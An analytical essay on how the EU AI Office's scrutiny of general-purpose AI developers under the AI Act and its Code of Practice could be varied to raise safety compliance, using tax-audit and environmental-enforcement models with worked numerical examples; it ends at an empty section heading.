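# Varying the Intensity of Regulatory Scrutiny to Raise Safety Compliance by AI Developers

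## What the EU code of practice offers developers, and what scrutiny consists of

The European Commission enforces the European Union's rules for makers of large AI models. In its guidance on signing the voluntary code of practice, it states that developers that do not adhere to the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For developers that do adhere, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they keep to the code, and they will enjoy "increased trust".

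Scrutiny here means everything a regulator does to find out what a firm is doing, from sending written questions to testing the firm's product. Scrutiny is differential when its frequency or depth depends on the firm's conduct. Tax offices and environmental inspectorates used differential scrutiny long before anyone regulated AI. Most of what researchers know about its effects comes from those fields, but AI regulation has its own law, code of practice and ambiguities.

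### What the law asks, and what the Code adds

The law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rules bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

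Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out four duties for every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

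That phrase covers a small group of leading developers. If a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has capabilities that bring systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or public safety across it. Article 55 also requires these developers to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and tampering.

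These duties are broad. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) exists largely to provide that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, is by far the most demanding and contains ten commitments. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, a web edition of the Code by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists all ten on one page.

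That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) centres on a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework that each developer is asked to write. In it, the developer defines tiers of systemic risk, explains which level of risk it will accept and why, describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. Once a model is on the market, the developer must assess at least every twelve months whether the Framework is still adequate and has been followed, and record any departures and the reasons for them. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the Framework's confirmation. Before releasing a model, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and what it did about them.

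The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code creates no new legal obligations. It is one way to meet existing duties, and developers may choose another. The Code also states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 53 gives a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity, to developers that meet a harmonised European technical standard. The Code's legal benefit is therefore modest, so much of its appeal must come from how the regulator treats developers that adopt it.

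### Signing is not adhering

To sign the Code, a senior executive with authority to bind the company emails a completed form to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and a developer can withdraw its signature at any time. It can also sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of the Code for the others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

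A signatory is a company that has signed the Code or some of its chapters. Adherence means doing what the Code says. A company can sign and do little, or it can decline to sign, perhaps because its lawyers dislike open-ended promises, and still run every evaluation the Code describes.

The Commission's statement about scrutiny refers to adherence to the code. But the Commission can see from the first day whether a developer has signed, and advisers to the industry have read the statement as being about signing. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, told clients that "The Code is King" and that developers who do not sign up may face enhanced scrutiny. That is a natural reading, but it replaces adherence with signing, which is easier.

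During the first year, if signatories did not carry out every commitment at once, the Commission's AI Office would consider them to be acting in good faith and help them catch up. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. From that date, its stated policy is to require full compliance from everyone, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

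It is not yet fully clear what full adherence involves. The eighth of the ten commitments covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. More than fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that one commitment, with a legal analysis, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a checklist. The commitments about acceptable risk probably need even more explanation. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This complaint applies with some force to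 the Framework, because a developer can keep faithfully to a Framework whose thresholds it chose itself. The only check on a lax choice is the requirement that the Framework be state of the art, together with the AI Office's willingness to argue about what that means.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over these developers run, roughly from mildest to most severe, as follows.

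1. **Requests for information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and answers. By the European Commission's summary of *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The first went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
2. **Model evaluations.** Under Article 92 the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how far in they may go. Access can extend to the source code, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the machines that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer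 cannot watch what the examiners try.
3. **Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission request steps to bring a developer into compliance. It can also request safeguards where an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. If the developer offers commitments of its own during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*.
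4. **Market restriction.** Under the same article the Commission can restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings, on a first-sight finding of a breach.
5. **Fines.** The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes 500 million euros.

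The order of the last two is debatable, because a large developer might well prefer paying 3% of its turnover once to losing its European customers for a year.

Only information requests and model evaluations count as scrutiny, because only they give the Commission new information. The Commission may respond to what it learns with corrective measures, market restrictions or fines. Its statement to developers outside the Code covers only requests and evaluations, and it does not threaten them with harsher penalties for the same breach.

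Still, scrutiny and penalties connect in two places. One is the list of offences in the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. A developer can be liable for breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request, supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", or refusing access to a model. Each further request therefore gives a developer another occasion to commit a finable offence, even if its models are perfectly safe, so companies that receive more requests need more lawyers.

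The other connection is the size of the fine. Article 101 requires the Commission, when setting a fine, to take account of commitments the developer "made" in a code of practice. Read literally, that would require only a signature. The Commission has indicated that it means commitments the developer has carried out, and that it may reduce the fine for them. No one has yet argued the point before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under the article.

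### Why treat outsiders differently?

The Commission explains that the AI Office will have "less of an understanding" of how a developer outside the Code is meeting its duties, and so will typically need more detailed information, including about changes to a model over its lifetime. A signatory to the safety chapter has already sent in a Framework and a Model Report whose contents the Code prescribes. It can also sit on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to keep application of the Code consistent. A developer outside the Code has to describe its measures in its own terms, and the Commission expects it to explain why they suffice, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. On this informational reading, extra requests supply whatever information is still missing. They are not a punishment, and there should be fewer of them as the developer explains itself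 better.

The explanation fits the safety chapter well but the Transparency chapter badly. Signatories to the Transparency chapter complete the *Model Documentation Form*, but the AI Office receives the entries meant for it only when it asks for them. An ordinary developer that signs this chapter therefore tells the Office little in advance beyond its intention to keep a completed form on file.

The other possibility, the incentive reading, is that the regulator wants the prospect of extra requests to persuade developers to sign. The Commission has not given this as its reason, and it would be awkward to state as the purpose of an Article 91 request. But the expected burden matters more to a developer than the motive. If its lawyers believe that signing will spare it several rounds of questions, the statement works as an incentive whatever the Commission intended.

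The two readings would lead an official at the AI Office to act differently. If a developer refuses to sign but volunteers its full test results, its internal risk thresholds and a careful gap analysis, the official can leave it alone under the informational reading, since there is little left to ask. Under the incentive reading, the official has to keep asking questions, or other developers will notice that signing brings no benefit. If a signatory's reports are complete and alarming, the official has no reason under the informational reading to ask it fewer questions than other developers, whereas a regulator intent on rewarding signatories would be tempted to ask fewer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents, which is at least some evidence that signing does not shield developers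 from scrutiny.

The statement also contains no figures. A developer outside the Code "may" receive "a larger number" of requests, but it cannot tell whether that means two or twenty. Economists' standard calculation for tax evasion, which weighs the gain from cheating against the chance and size of a penalty, requires a figure here.

### What the difference could depend on

The AI Office could base the intensity of its scrutiny on any of three criteria, and developers would have to do very different things under each.

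Signature is the easiest criterion to use, because the Office has the list of signatories. It is also the easiest for a developer to meet, since signing takes an executive's afternoon and some legal advice, and the company can withdraw later. Signing might still lead to real work, because a signatory to the safety chapter has to produce a Framework that outsiders will read. But the developer would receive lighter scrutiny for signing, whether or not it had done that work.

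Reducing scrutiny for verified adherence would reward the conduct the regulator cares about, but the AI Office can verify adherence only through the scrutiny it is supposed to reduce. It could still save some effort by checking a signatory thoroughly once and lightly for a while afterwards, or by reading the Model Reports it receives anyway and asking for more only where they seem to lack detail. How much it can safely save depends on how much it can learn about a developer's conduct from the developer's own report.

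Past findings are a third basis. A developer whose last examination found a breach would face closer scrutiny for some time, and one with a clean record would face less, whether or not either had signed the Code. The appeal is that a breach would have later consequences even if the fine was small. This approach needs a record of examinations, which the AI Office could not start building until its powers began in August 2026. The implementing regulation includes a limited version of the idea by letting the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks binding commitments or if the decision to close rested on misleading information.

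The Commission's statement refers to adherence and its public list records signatures, but neither mentions past findings. If signing were in practice enough to get lighter scrutiny, a developer that would have tested its models carefully anyway could sign and change nothing, and one that would not have could sign and carry on as before until somebody checked. Because the list of signatories would grow in both cases, the evidence needs to show whether a difference in scrutiny changes how much effort developers put into safety or only who signs.

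## The tax audit model applied to a developer's safety effort

Economists usually analyse whether inspection changes behaviour with a model from research on tax. In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described a taxpayer who knows his own income and decides how much of it to declare to a tax office that does not. If the office doesn't audit him, he keeps the tax on whatever he left out, but if it does, he pays a penalty on the undeclared income at a rate higher than the tax. He under-declares when the expected penalty is less than the tax he would avoid.

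In 1974, Shlomo Yitzhaki corrected the penalty in Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. They had made it a share of the undeclared income, but many tax laws set it as a multiple of the unpaid tax. Under such a law, a higher tax rate raises the gain from hiding a euro and the penalty for hiding it in the same proportion. Whether it pays to start cheating therefore depends only on the chance of an audit and the size of the multiple, not on the tax rate.

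The bet carries over to an AI developer if the cost of the safety work that the law requires takes the place of the tax. A large company can absorb a fine more easily than a household can, so assume that it cares only about its costs on average. It complies when

*q* × *d* × *F* ≥ *C*

The examination probability, *q*, is the chance that the regulator examines the firm in a given period. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an examination finds a breach if there is one. *F* is the fine and *C* is the cost of complying.

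In a hypothetical case, a developer must spend 50 million euros a year to comply, the likely fine for a breach is 300 million, and an examination finds an existing breach half the time. Each examination then costs a non-complying developer 150 million in fines on average, so the developer complies if the chance of an examination each year is at least one in three. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, so a fine of 300 million is possible only for a developer with a turnover of at least 10 billion. A developer with a turnover of one billion could be fined at most 30 million. With the same 50 million compliance cost, it would not comply even if the AI Office examined it every year and found every breach.

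Yitzhaki's correction matters here because the AI Act does not follow it. The maximum fine depends on turnover, not on the money a developer saved by skipping safety work. If the cost of complying rose to 100 million, the break-even probability would double from one third to two thirds. If the Act instead set the fine at six times the cost avoided, initially also 300 million, the break-even probability would stay at one third however expensive safety became.

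It is uncertain whether that cost will rise or fall. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI systems will soon do much of the work cheaply, including running evaluations, probing models for weaknesses and filing transparency reports. If that halved the cost to 25 million, the break-even probability would fall to one sixth. But O'Keefe and Frazier also count the opportunity cost of regulation, meaning what a firm would have earned by using the same resources elsewhere, and they think it may be much the larger cost over time. For a developer in a race, most of this opportunity cost is probably delay, and automating the paperwork does not remove a delay that the test results require.

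*C* may therefore be hard for a regulator to estimate, and *F* has a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same rule but adds the firm's other losses to the fine. For an AI developer, these might come from losing customers or being ordered to withdraw a model. If they came to another 300 million, the break-even would again be one sixth. More frequent or sharper examinations make such losses more likely, but a higher fine does not, which is a reason to emphasize detection over penalties.

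### Private gains, the cost of answering, and harm

Safety work also brings a developer some revenue, since a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice loses business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several competing firms build on one provider's model. Competition generally led the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that its safety work has for the other firms. The companies that the Code addresses are in the provider's position, so they probably gain something from their safety work, but less than its full value. If that gain were 20 million, the net cost of complying would be 30 million and the break-even probability one fifth. The model covers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic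 risks, so it gives little reassurance about the hazards that the Code's safety chapter covers.

Answering an examination also costs money, mostly for the time of lawyers and engineers. Suppose it costs 10 million. An examined developer pays this whether or not it complies, so the sum does not appear in the condition. It does matter when a developer chooses between two groups that the regulator examines at different rates.

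The condition also leaves out harm to the public. The developer compares the cost of safety work with the fine, but the public bears most of the harm from an accident. Suppose that skipping the work adds a 1% chance each year of an accident costing 10 billion euros. The expected harm is then 100 million euros a year, twice the cost of preventing it, and the developer has no reason to count it. The regulator can't raise the fine to match the worst cases because of the ceiling. Examinations of AI developers are therefore also useful for preventing harm, a use that tax audits mostly lack. A tax office that misses an evader this year may still collect the money later, but an examiner has to find a dangerous gap in a developer's safeguards before it leads to an accident.

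### The four choices

A developer chooses whether to sign the Code and whether to do the safety work, so it has four options. Suppose at first that the AI Office examines every developer with probability 0.5, whether or not it has signed. A developer that does the safety work pays 50 million for it and an average of 5 million to answer examinations, for an expected total of 55 million. A developer that skips the work still pays an average of 5 million to answer examinations and expects 75 million in fines, for a total of 80 million. The developer therefore does the work, and it gains nothing by signing.

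Suppose the Office examines signatories with probability 0.1 and everyone else with probability 0.5, as before. Signing and complying costs 51 million, while signing without complying costs 16 million, including an expected fine of 15 million. The developer that used to comply now signs the Code and stops doing the safety work.

| Average cost, in millions of euros | Everyone at 0.5 | Signatories at 0.1, others at 0.5 | Signatories at 0.4, others at 0.8 |
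|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and comply | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| Sign and not comply | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Stay out and comply | 55 | 55 | 58 |
| Stay out and not comply | 80 | 80 | 128 |

The last column shows a different way of favouring signatories. The gap between the two groups' rates is again 0.4, and a complying developer again saves 4 million by signing. But the signatories' rate is above the break-even of one third, so the cheapest choice is to sign and comply. Whether a developer signs depends on the gap between the two rates, but whether it does the work after signing depends only on the signatories' rate. Raising the rate for outsiders, even to certainty, would make the Code more attractive but would not increase the effort of those who had signed it.

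Lighter scrutiny also benefits non-complying developers far more than complying ones. When the rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1, a complying developer saves 4 million in answering costs. A non-complying developer saves 64 million, because it also avoids most of its expected fines. The European Commission describes the benefit of the Code as "reduced administrative burden", which covers the 4 million in answering costs but not the 60 million in expected fines.

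Keeping the examination rate for signatories at 0.4 would take discipline. With 21 signatories to the whole Code, it would mean eight or nine examinations a year, compared with two at a rate of 0.1. If the policy worked, the examiners would find no violations, and an official with a limited budget would have good reason to send them elsewhere. A signatory could then safely stop complying. Game theorists call this an inspection game. When the inspector cannot commit to a rate in advance, in the usual solution some firms cheat some of the time, just often enough to make inspection worthwhile.

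The Commission has not committed to any audit rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people and firms that game a scoring rule, distinguishes audits that the inspector publicly commits to from audits that nobody can observe beforehand. With a public commitment, deterrence depends on the true rate. Without one, it depends on the rate the audited parties believe, which the paper assumes is no higher than the true rate. Under that assumption, a regulator that examines four signatories in ten but lets them think it examines one in ten gets only the effort that a rate of one in ten would produce. Signatories might overestimate the rate, however, especially if their lawyers are paid to warn them of risks.

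### Whether disclosure makes up for fewer examinations

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) reasons that signatories "will be transparent about the measures they implement" and that this transparency leads to trust. In the audit model, violations are easier to detect when a developer sends the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports, so the Office can examine that developer less often with the same deterrent effect.

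That is partly right. If disclosure made detection certain, the break-even probability for signatories would fall from one third to one sixth, so a rate of 0.2 would be enough. A rate of 0.1 still would not, because a signatory would pay 31 million on average if it did not comply and 51 million if it did.

American tax law has a precedent for the idea. *Tax Enforcement for Gamers* (Zelenak, 2009) describes how the United States dealt with tax shelters, deals that make little sense apart from the tax they save. Buyers had relied on never being audited, or on the auditor failing to spot the shelter. From 2003 the Treasury required anyone who took part in a wide class of transactions to declare it on a statement attached to their tax return. In 2004 Congress added fines for failing to do so, which for individuals were $10,000 each time, or $100,000 if the tax office had listed the deal as avoidance.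 Advisers also had to report the deals and keep lists of their clients. Zelenak concluded that buyers should now assume they were nearly certain to be detected, and that a penalty of only 20% of the underpaid tax was therefore enough to deter many of them.

Zelenak's evidence that it worked is thin, consisting mainly of remarks by the head of the Internal Revenue Service and its departing chief counsel about their own agency's success. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is fairer than rare examination with huge fines. Zelenak imagined ten taxpayers who each use a shelter to try to avoid 100,000 dollars of tax. The state can charge each of them 120,000 dollars, or it can charge one of them 1.2 million. The average charge is the same, but in the second case nine of them pay nothing and the tenth pays for all ten.

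The shelter rules had two advantages that the Code lacks. A shelter was a particular transaction that the taxpayer either reported or did not, and a second party with its own liability also had to report it. A developer writes its own Framework and Model Reports, and a missing safeguard can be hard to spot in a document that describes the others at length. According to the European Commission's guidance, companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. But these sources help to catch outsiders just as much as signatories, and outsiders must also report their measures to the Office. Signing may therefore make only a modest difference to the detection probability, and that difference has to justify the lower rate.

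A developer that intends to cheat will also take care over how its reports read. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) models a taxpayer who works to conceal income while the tax office works to find it, so the chance of detection depends on both efforts. When both sides compete in this way, the state's expected net revenue does not change with the auditors' efficiency or the size of the fine. This result concerns revenue rather than compliance, but it is a reason not to treat the detection probability as something the regulator sets alone.

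The Commission's answer is stronger if the reports expose breaches before anyone opens an examination. With the examination rate still at 0.1 and the detection probability at one half, suppose that reading a non-complying signatory's reports revealed the breach about one time in eight. The total chance of being caught would then reach one in six, and the developer would comply. One in eight is a modest requirement for a staff that reads closely. The case for lighter scrutiny therefore depends on the staff the Office assigns to reading and on how specific the reports are. Reading reports is also a form of scrutiny, so the Office would be replacing one kind with a cheaper kind.

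De Simone, Sansing and Seidman modelled schemes of this type, in which a company discloses more to the tax office, in *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?* Their model suggests that both sides gain in many settings because the total cost of auditing and complying falls. In the 2012 working paper they add that such a scheme becomes more attractive to both sides as the tax office gets better at identifying doubtful positions on its own. That fits the arithmetic above, since disclosure replaces examination best where the regulator could have found the problem anyway. Lower combined costs do not mean that companies pay more tax, though, and would not mean that developers did more safety work.

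### What lighter scrutiny must depend on

A regulator that offers an easier regime to volunteers needs a way to keep out those who want it for the wrong reasons. In *Revealing Choices*, Raskolnikov (2009) proposed one for American taxpayers, who would choose between a regime with high penalties and one with low penalties. Anyone choosing low penalties would have to accept that, in a dispute, the tax office was right unless the taxpayer could show otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". People who never take aggressive positions would lose nothing by agreeing to that, but people who rely on loopholes would lose a great deal, so they would choose the high penalties and thereby reveal to the tax office which kind of taxpayer they are.

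As Zelenak reports, Raskolnikov conceded that outright evaders would choose the lenient regime anyway, because they have no legal case to lose and a presumption in the government's favour does not hurt them. He proposed barring likely evaders from it, including people with a previous finding of evasion. A developer that signs the Code with no intention of following it is in the same position as an evader. Raskolnikov also wanted the government to promise not to use taxpayers' choice of regime to decide whom to audit. The Commission's policy does use developers' choice to decide whom to scrutinise, at least if signing is taken as the sign of adherence.

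For the developer above, with signatories at 0.1, not complying is 35 million cheaper than complying. To restore compliance, the terms of signing would have to cost a non-complying developer at least 35 million more than a complying one. Requiring only a signature on a form would not do this, because it costs both the same.

Alternatively, a signatory could get the rate of 0.1 only after producing evidence of its safety work, and otherwise stay at 0.5. Complying developers would always pass this check. A non-complying developer would pay an average of 16 million if it passed and 80 million if it failed. Signing without complying would stop being the cheapest choice once the check rejected at least 55% of non-complying developers. That threshold would be hard to reach by reading a company's description of itself, but fairly easy to reach by rerunning a sample of its evaluations.

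Lighter scrutiny therefore has to depend on evidence that developers usually couldn't produce without doing the safety work, and those who produce it should still face some chance of examination. Reducing fines for commitments a developer has carried out raises a similar problem. If the Commission cut this developer's fine by a third for the parts of the Code it did follow, the break-even probability for the parts it skipped would rise from one third to one half. A discount for partial adherence is therefore a reason to examine signatories more often.

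### Where the arithmetic is weakest

This analysis assumes that examiners can tell compliance from non-compliance. The AI Act's standards are vague enough that an examiner might find a breach at a developer that has done everything it reasonably could. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first. Suppose that examiners wrongly find a breach at a complying developer one time in five. If every developer has a 0.5 probability of being examined, complying now costs 85 million on average and not complying still costs 80 million, so that rate no longer secures compliance. The break-even probability rises from one third to five ninths. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* includes a related result, in which false positives reduce the benefits of auditing and can lead the regulator to penalise too much. Vagueness can also have the opposite effect, since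 a cautious developer may do more than the law requires to avoid breaching an unclear standard.

The detection probability is just as uncertain, and small changes in it matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the defects in them, so the chance of catching any particular defect in one audit is 0.32. If we use 0.32 instead of one half, the developer examined with probability 0.5 expects 48 million in fines against 50 million in compliance costs, which narrowly favors not complying. Over three annual audits the chance of detection rises to 0.686, so a defect that stays in place is likely to be found eventually.

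Lighter scrutiny may also mean shallower examinations. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained system. The auditor chooses how intensively to test, and more intensive testing makes detection more likely. If signatories had a lower examination probability of 0.1 and each examination were also half as likely to find a breach, a non-complying signatory's expected fine would drop to 7.5 million. The Commission's statement mentions the number of requests but gives little information about their depth.

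A developer can also do only part of the safety work, by running half the evaluations or rushing all of them. Suppose half the work costs 25 million and looks so much like the whole that an examination catches the shortfall only one time in ten. If every developer has a 0.5 chance of examination, half effort costs 45 million on average and full effort costs 55 million, so the developer does half the work even at the rate that seemed to guarantee compliance. For a signatory with a 0.1 chance, half effort costs 29 million and no effort costs 16 million, so the lower rate moves it from half the work to none. Developers that write their own risk thresholds have plenty of room for such shortfalls.

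Some formal work on AI regulation treats safety as a matter of degree but assumes that the rules are enforced. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, let a model's creator and the specialist firms that adapt it choose how much to invest in safety. The regulator sets a minimum, with penalties strict enough that everyone meets it. A weak minimum for the specialists alone can reduce safety, because the creator relies on them to reach the required level and cuts its own spending. Suitable minimums for both avoid this. The AI Act binds the creators too. But if the AI Office examined signatories so rarely that their minimum had no force, while the firms downstream still had to meet theirs, the result might be much like the weak, specialist-only minimum that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

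The estimate of a likely fine of 300 million euros assumes that every finding leads to a fine. The Commission describes its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", with informal cooperation and structured dialogues, and a first finding may well end in a plan of correction. If one finding in five led to a fine, the average would be 60 million, and a non-complying developer would lose an average of 30 million per examination. Even an examination every year would not make it comply, because it would save 50 million by skipping the safety work. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, a company that fails its audit also has to carry out the deletion it had skipped. If a developer likewise had to do the skipped work after a finding, the break-even probability of examination would be about 0.9. Examinations that frequent are possible in principle but well beyond anything the Commission has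 suggested.

Economists ran into the same difficulty with tax. Raskolnikov quotes Michael Graetz and Louis Wilde, who wrote in 1985 that on the standard theory "no one should have paid the taxes they owed" during the 1970s. Americans paid more than four fifths of them. Part of the reason is that employers report and withhold tax on wages, which leaves wage earners little opportunity to cheat. But many people pay out of habit, duty or fear of shame, even when they could get away with cheating. The theory predicts too little compliance from such people, and it may do the same for developers whose staff care about safety. A company whose lawyers calculate its exposure is closer to the taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model. Even that company might comply more than the model predicts if a breach this year brought closer examination for years afterwards, because the model covers only a single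 year.

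## Models in which scrutiny depends on past or relative conduct

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms complied with environmental rules much of the time even though enforcement was weak. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same question, notes that the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and that when it did, the likely penalty was small compared with the cost of complying. Under the one-year calculation in the tax model, most firms would have done better not to comply.

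The agency could not simply raise the fines. Many states capped them, and *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives the example of a cap of 5,000 dollars a day. Harrington also thought that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair" (quoted in Heyes, 2000, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*). And a company can't lose more than it owns, which is why some American corporations moved their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

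Poor records may explain part of the puzzle. Heyes points out that an agency lists a firm as compliant until the agency has shown otherwise. A 1979 report by Congress's auditors estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were, so there may have been less compliance than the official figures showed. An early White House study found 65% of industrial sources in violation, but only 11% of the time. This pattern fits Harrington's model better, because firms in it break the rules for a while and then stop.

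### From tax records to two groups

Harrington borrowed his approach from work on tax. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982), in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system*, let the chance of an audit depend on whether the tax office had caught the taxpayer under-reporting before. Greenberg's *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984) extended the idea to three groups. The tax office audits a small first group fairly often, a large second group rarely and a third group always. If it catches someone cheating in the first group, it moves him to the second. If an audit there finds him honest, he returns to the first, but if it catches him cheating again, he goes to the third and never leaves.

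That prospect is bad enough that even a small chance of audit keeps the second group honest. The third group therefore stays empty, and cheating occurs only in the small first group. Greenberg showed that a tax office could make evasion as rare as it liked on a given budget if taxpayers cared enough about the future.

Cason and Gangadharan note that if auditors sometimes wrongly find a violation, every firm under this scheme eventually ends up in the third group, though this could take a long time. If an AI regulator examined a compliant developer one year in ten and wrongly found a violation in one examination in five, the developer would reach the third group after about 300 years on average. With an examination every other year, it would take about 60 years.

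In Harrington's model, the regulator examines a trusted group of firms rarely and a targeted group often. If it finds a breach by a trusted firm, it moves that firm to the targeted group. If it finds a targeted firm complying, it gives that firm a chance of returning to the trusted group.

This example uses the developer from the tax model, which must spend 50 million euros a year to comply and expects a fine of 150 million from each examination if it is in breach. We assume for now that an examination always finds a breach, so the fine is 150 million. The AI Office examines trusted developers with probability 0.1 and targeted ones with probability 0.25, and one clean examination always restores trust. A developer that the Office doesn't examine stays in its group. The developer values a euro next year at 90 cents today.

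Both rates are below one third, the break-even probability in the one-year model, so that model predicts a breach in either group. A developer that also considers later years would comply in one of the groups. The table gives its total expected costs from now on, assuming it takes the cheaper course in every later year.

| Total expected cost, in millions of euros | Complies this year | Breaches this year |
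|---|---|---|
| Trusted developer | 253 | 226 |
| Targeted developer | 310 | 317 |

Being targeted rather than trusted costs the developer 84 million over the years to come. While it is targeted, complying costs 50 million this year and breaching brings an expected fine of 37.5 million, so complying costs 12.5 million more. But complying also brings a one-in-four chance of regaining trust, which is worth 19 million today, so the developer complies. While it is trusted, the expected fine for a breach is only 15 million, and the one-in-ten chance of becoming targeted adds an expected loss of 8 million. The total of 23 million is less than the 50 million cost of complying, so the developer breaches.

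The developer therefore alternates between the two groups, in the long run spending about 29% of its time in the targeted group, where it complies, and the rest in the trusted group, where it does not. The AI Office examines it in about 14% of years. If the Office examined every developer at that rate, whatever its record, the expected fine would be 21 million a year and none would comply.

Economists call this extra deterrence, which comes from linking a breach today to heavier scrutiny tomorrow, enforcement leverage. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives a general formula for it. When examinations always find breaches and a clean one always restores trust, a targeted firm complies if

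*C* ≤ *q*₂*F* + *β* *q*₂ (*q*₂*F* − *q*₁*F*) / (1 − *β*(1 − *q*₁))

*q*₁ and *q*₂ are the examination probabilities in the trusted and targeted groups, and *β* is the value today of a euro next year. The first term is the ordinary expected fine, 37.5 million in the example. The second is the leverage, which adds almost 27 million, so a targeted developer complies if compliance costs it no more than 64 million.

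### Breaches by the trusted

Every breach in this example comes from a developer that the AI Office trusts. Cason and Gangadharan call the result ironic, since the "good guys" can cheat while the "bad guys" comply. A targeted developer spends 50 million a year on safety work because it hopes to return to the trusted group, where it can skip that work. If trusted developers also had to comply, targeted developers would have less reason to want to rejoin them.

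Leverage isn't always the best use of examinations. With the same number of examinations, the Office could pick 43% of developers, examine each with a probability of one third and ignore the rest. Those 43% would always comply, compared with 29% under the two groups.

Dividing developers into two groups works better when fines are so low that no examination rate would secure compliance by itself, as in the earlier case where only one finding in five led to a fine. If the Office then examined targeted developers with probability 0.6 and counted every finding against a developer's record, whether or not it led to a fine, a developer would comply while targeted, which would be about one year in seven. This is relevant to the AI Act because the Commission expects to settle many matters informally.

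*Regulatory dealing*, in which an agency tolerates breaches in some areas to get more compliance in others, is a rival explanation of the original puzzle. For example, an AI Office official might overlook a signatory's late paperwork in return for its cooperation on safety testing. To an outsider, this could look much like lenient treatment of a trusted group, even though the Office had not used anyone's record to decide how often to examine signatories.

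### Errors, hidden costs and limited staff

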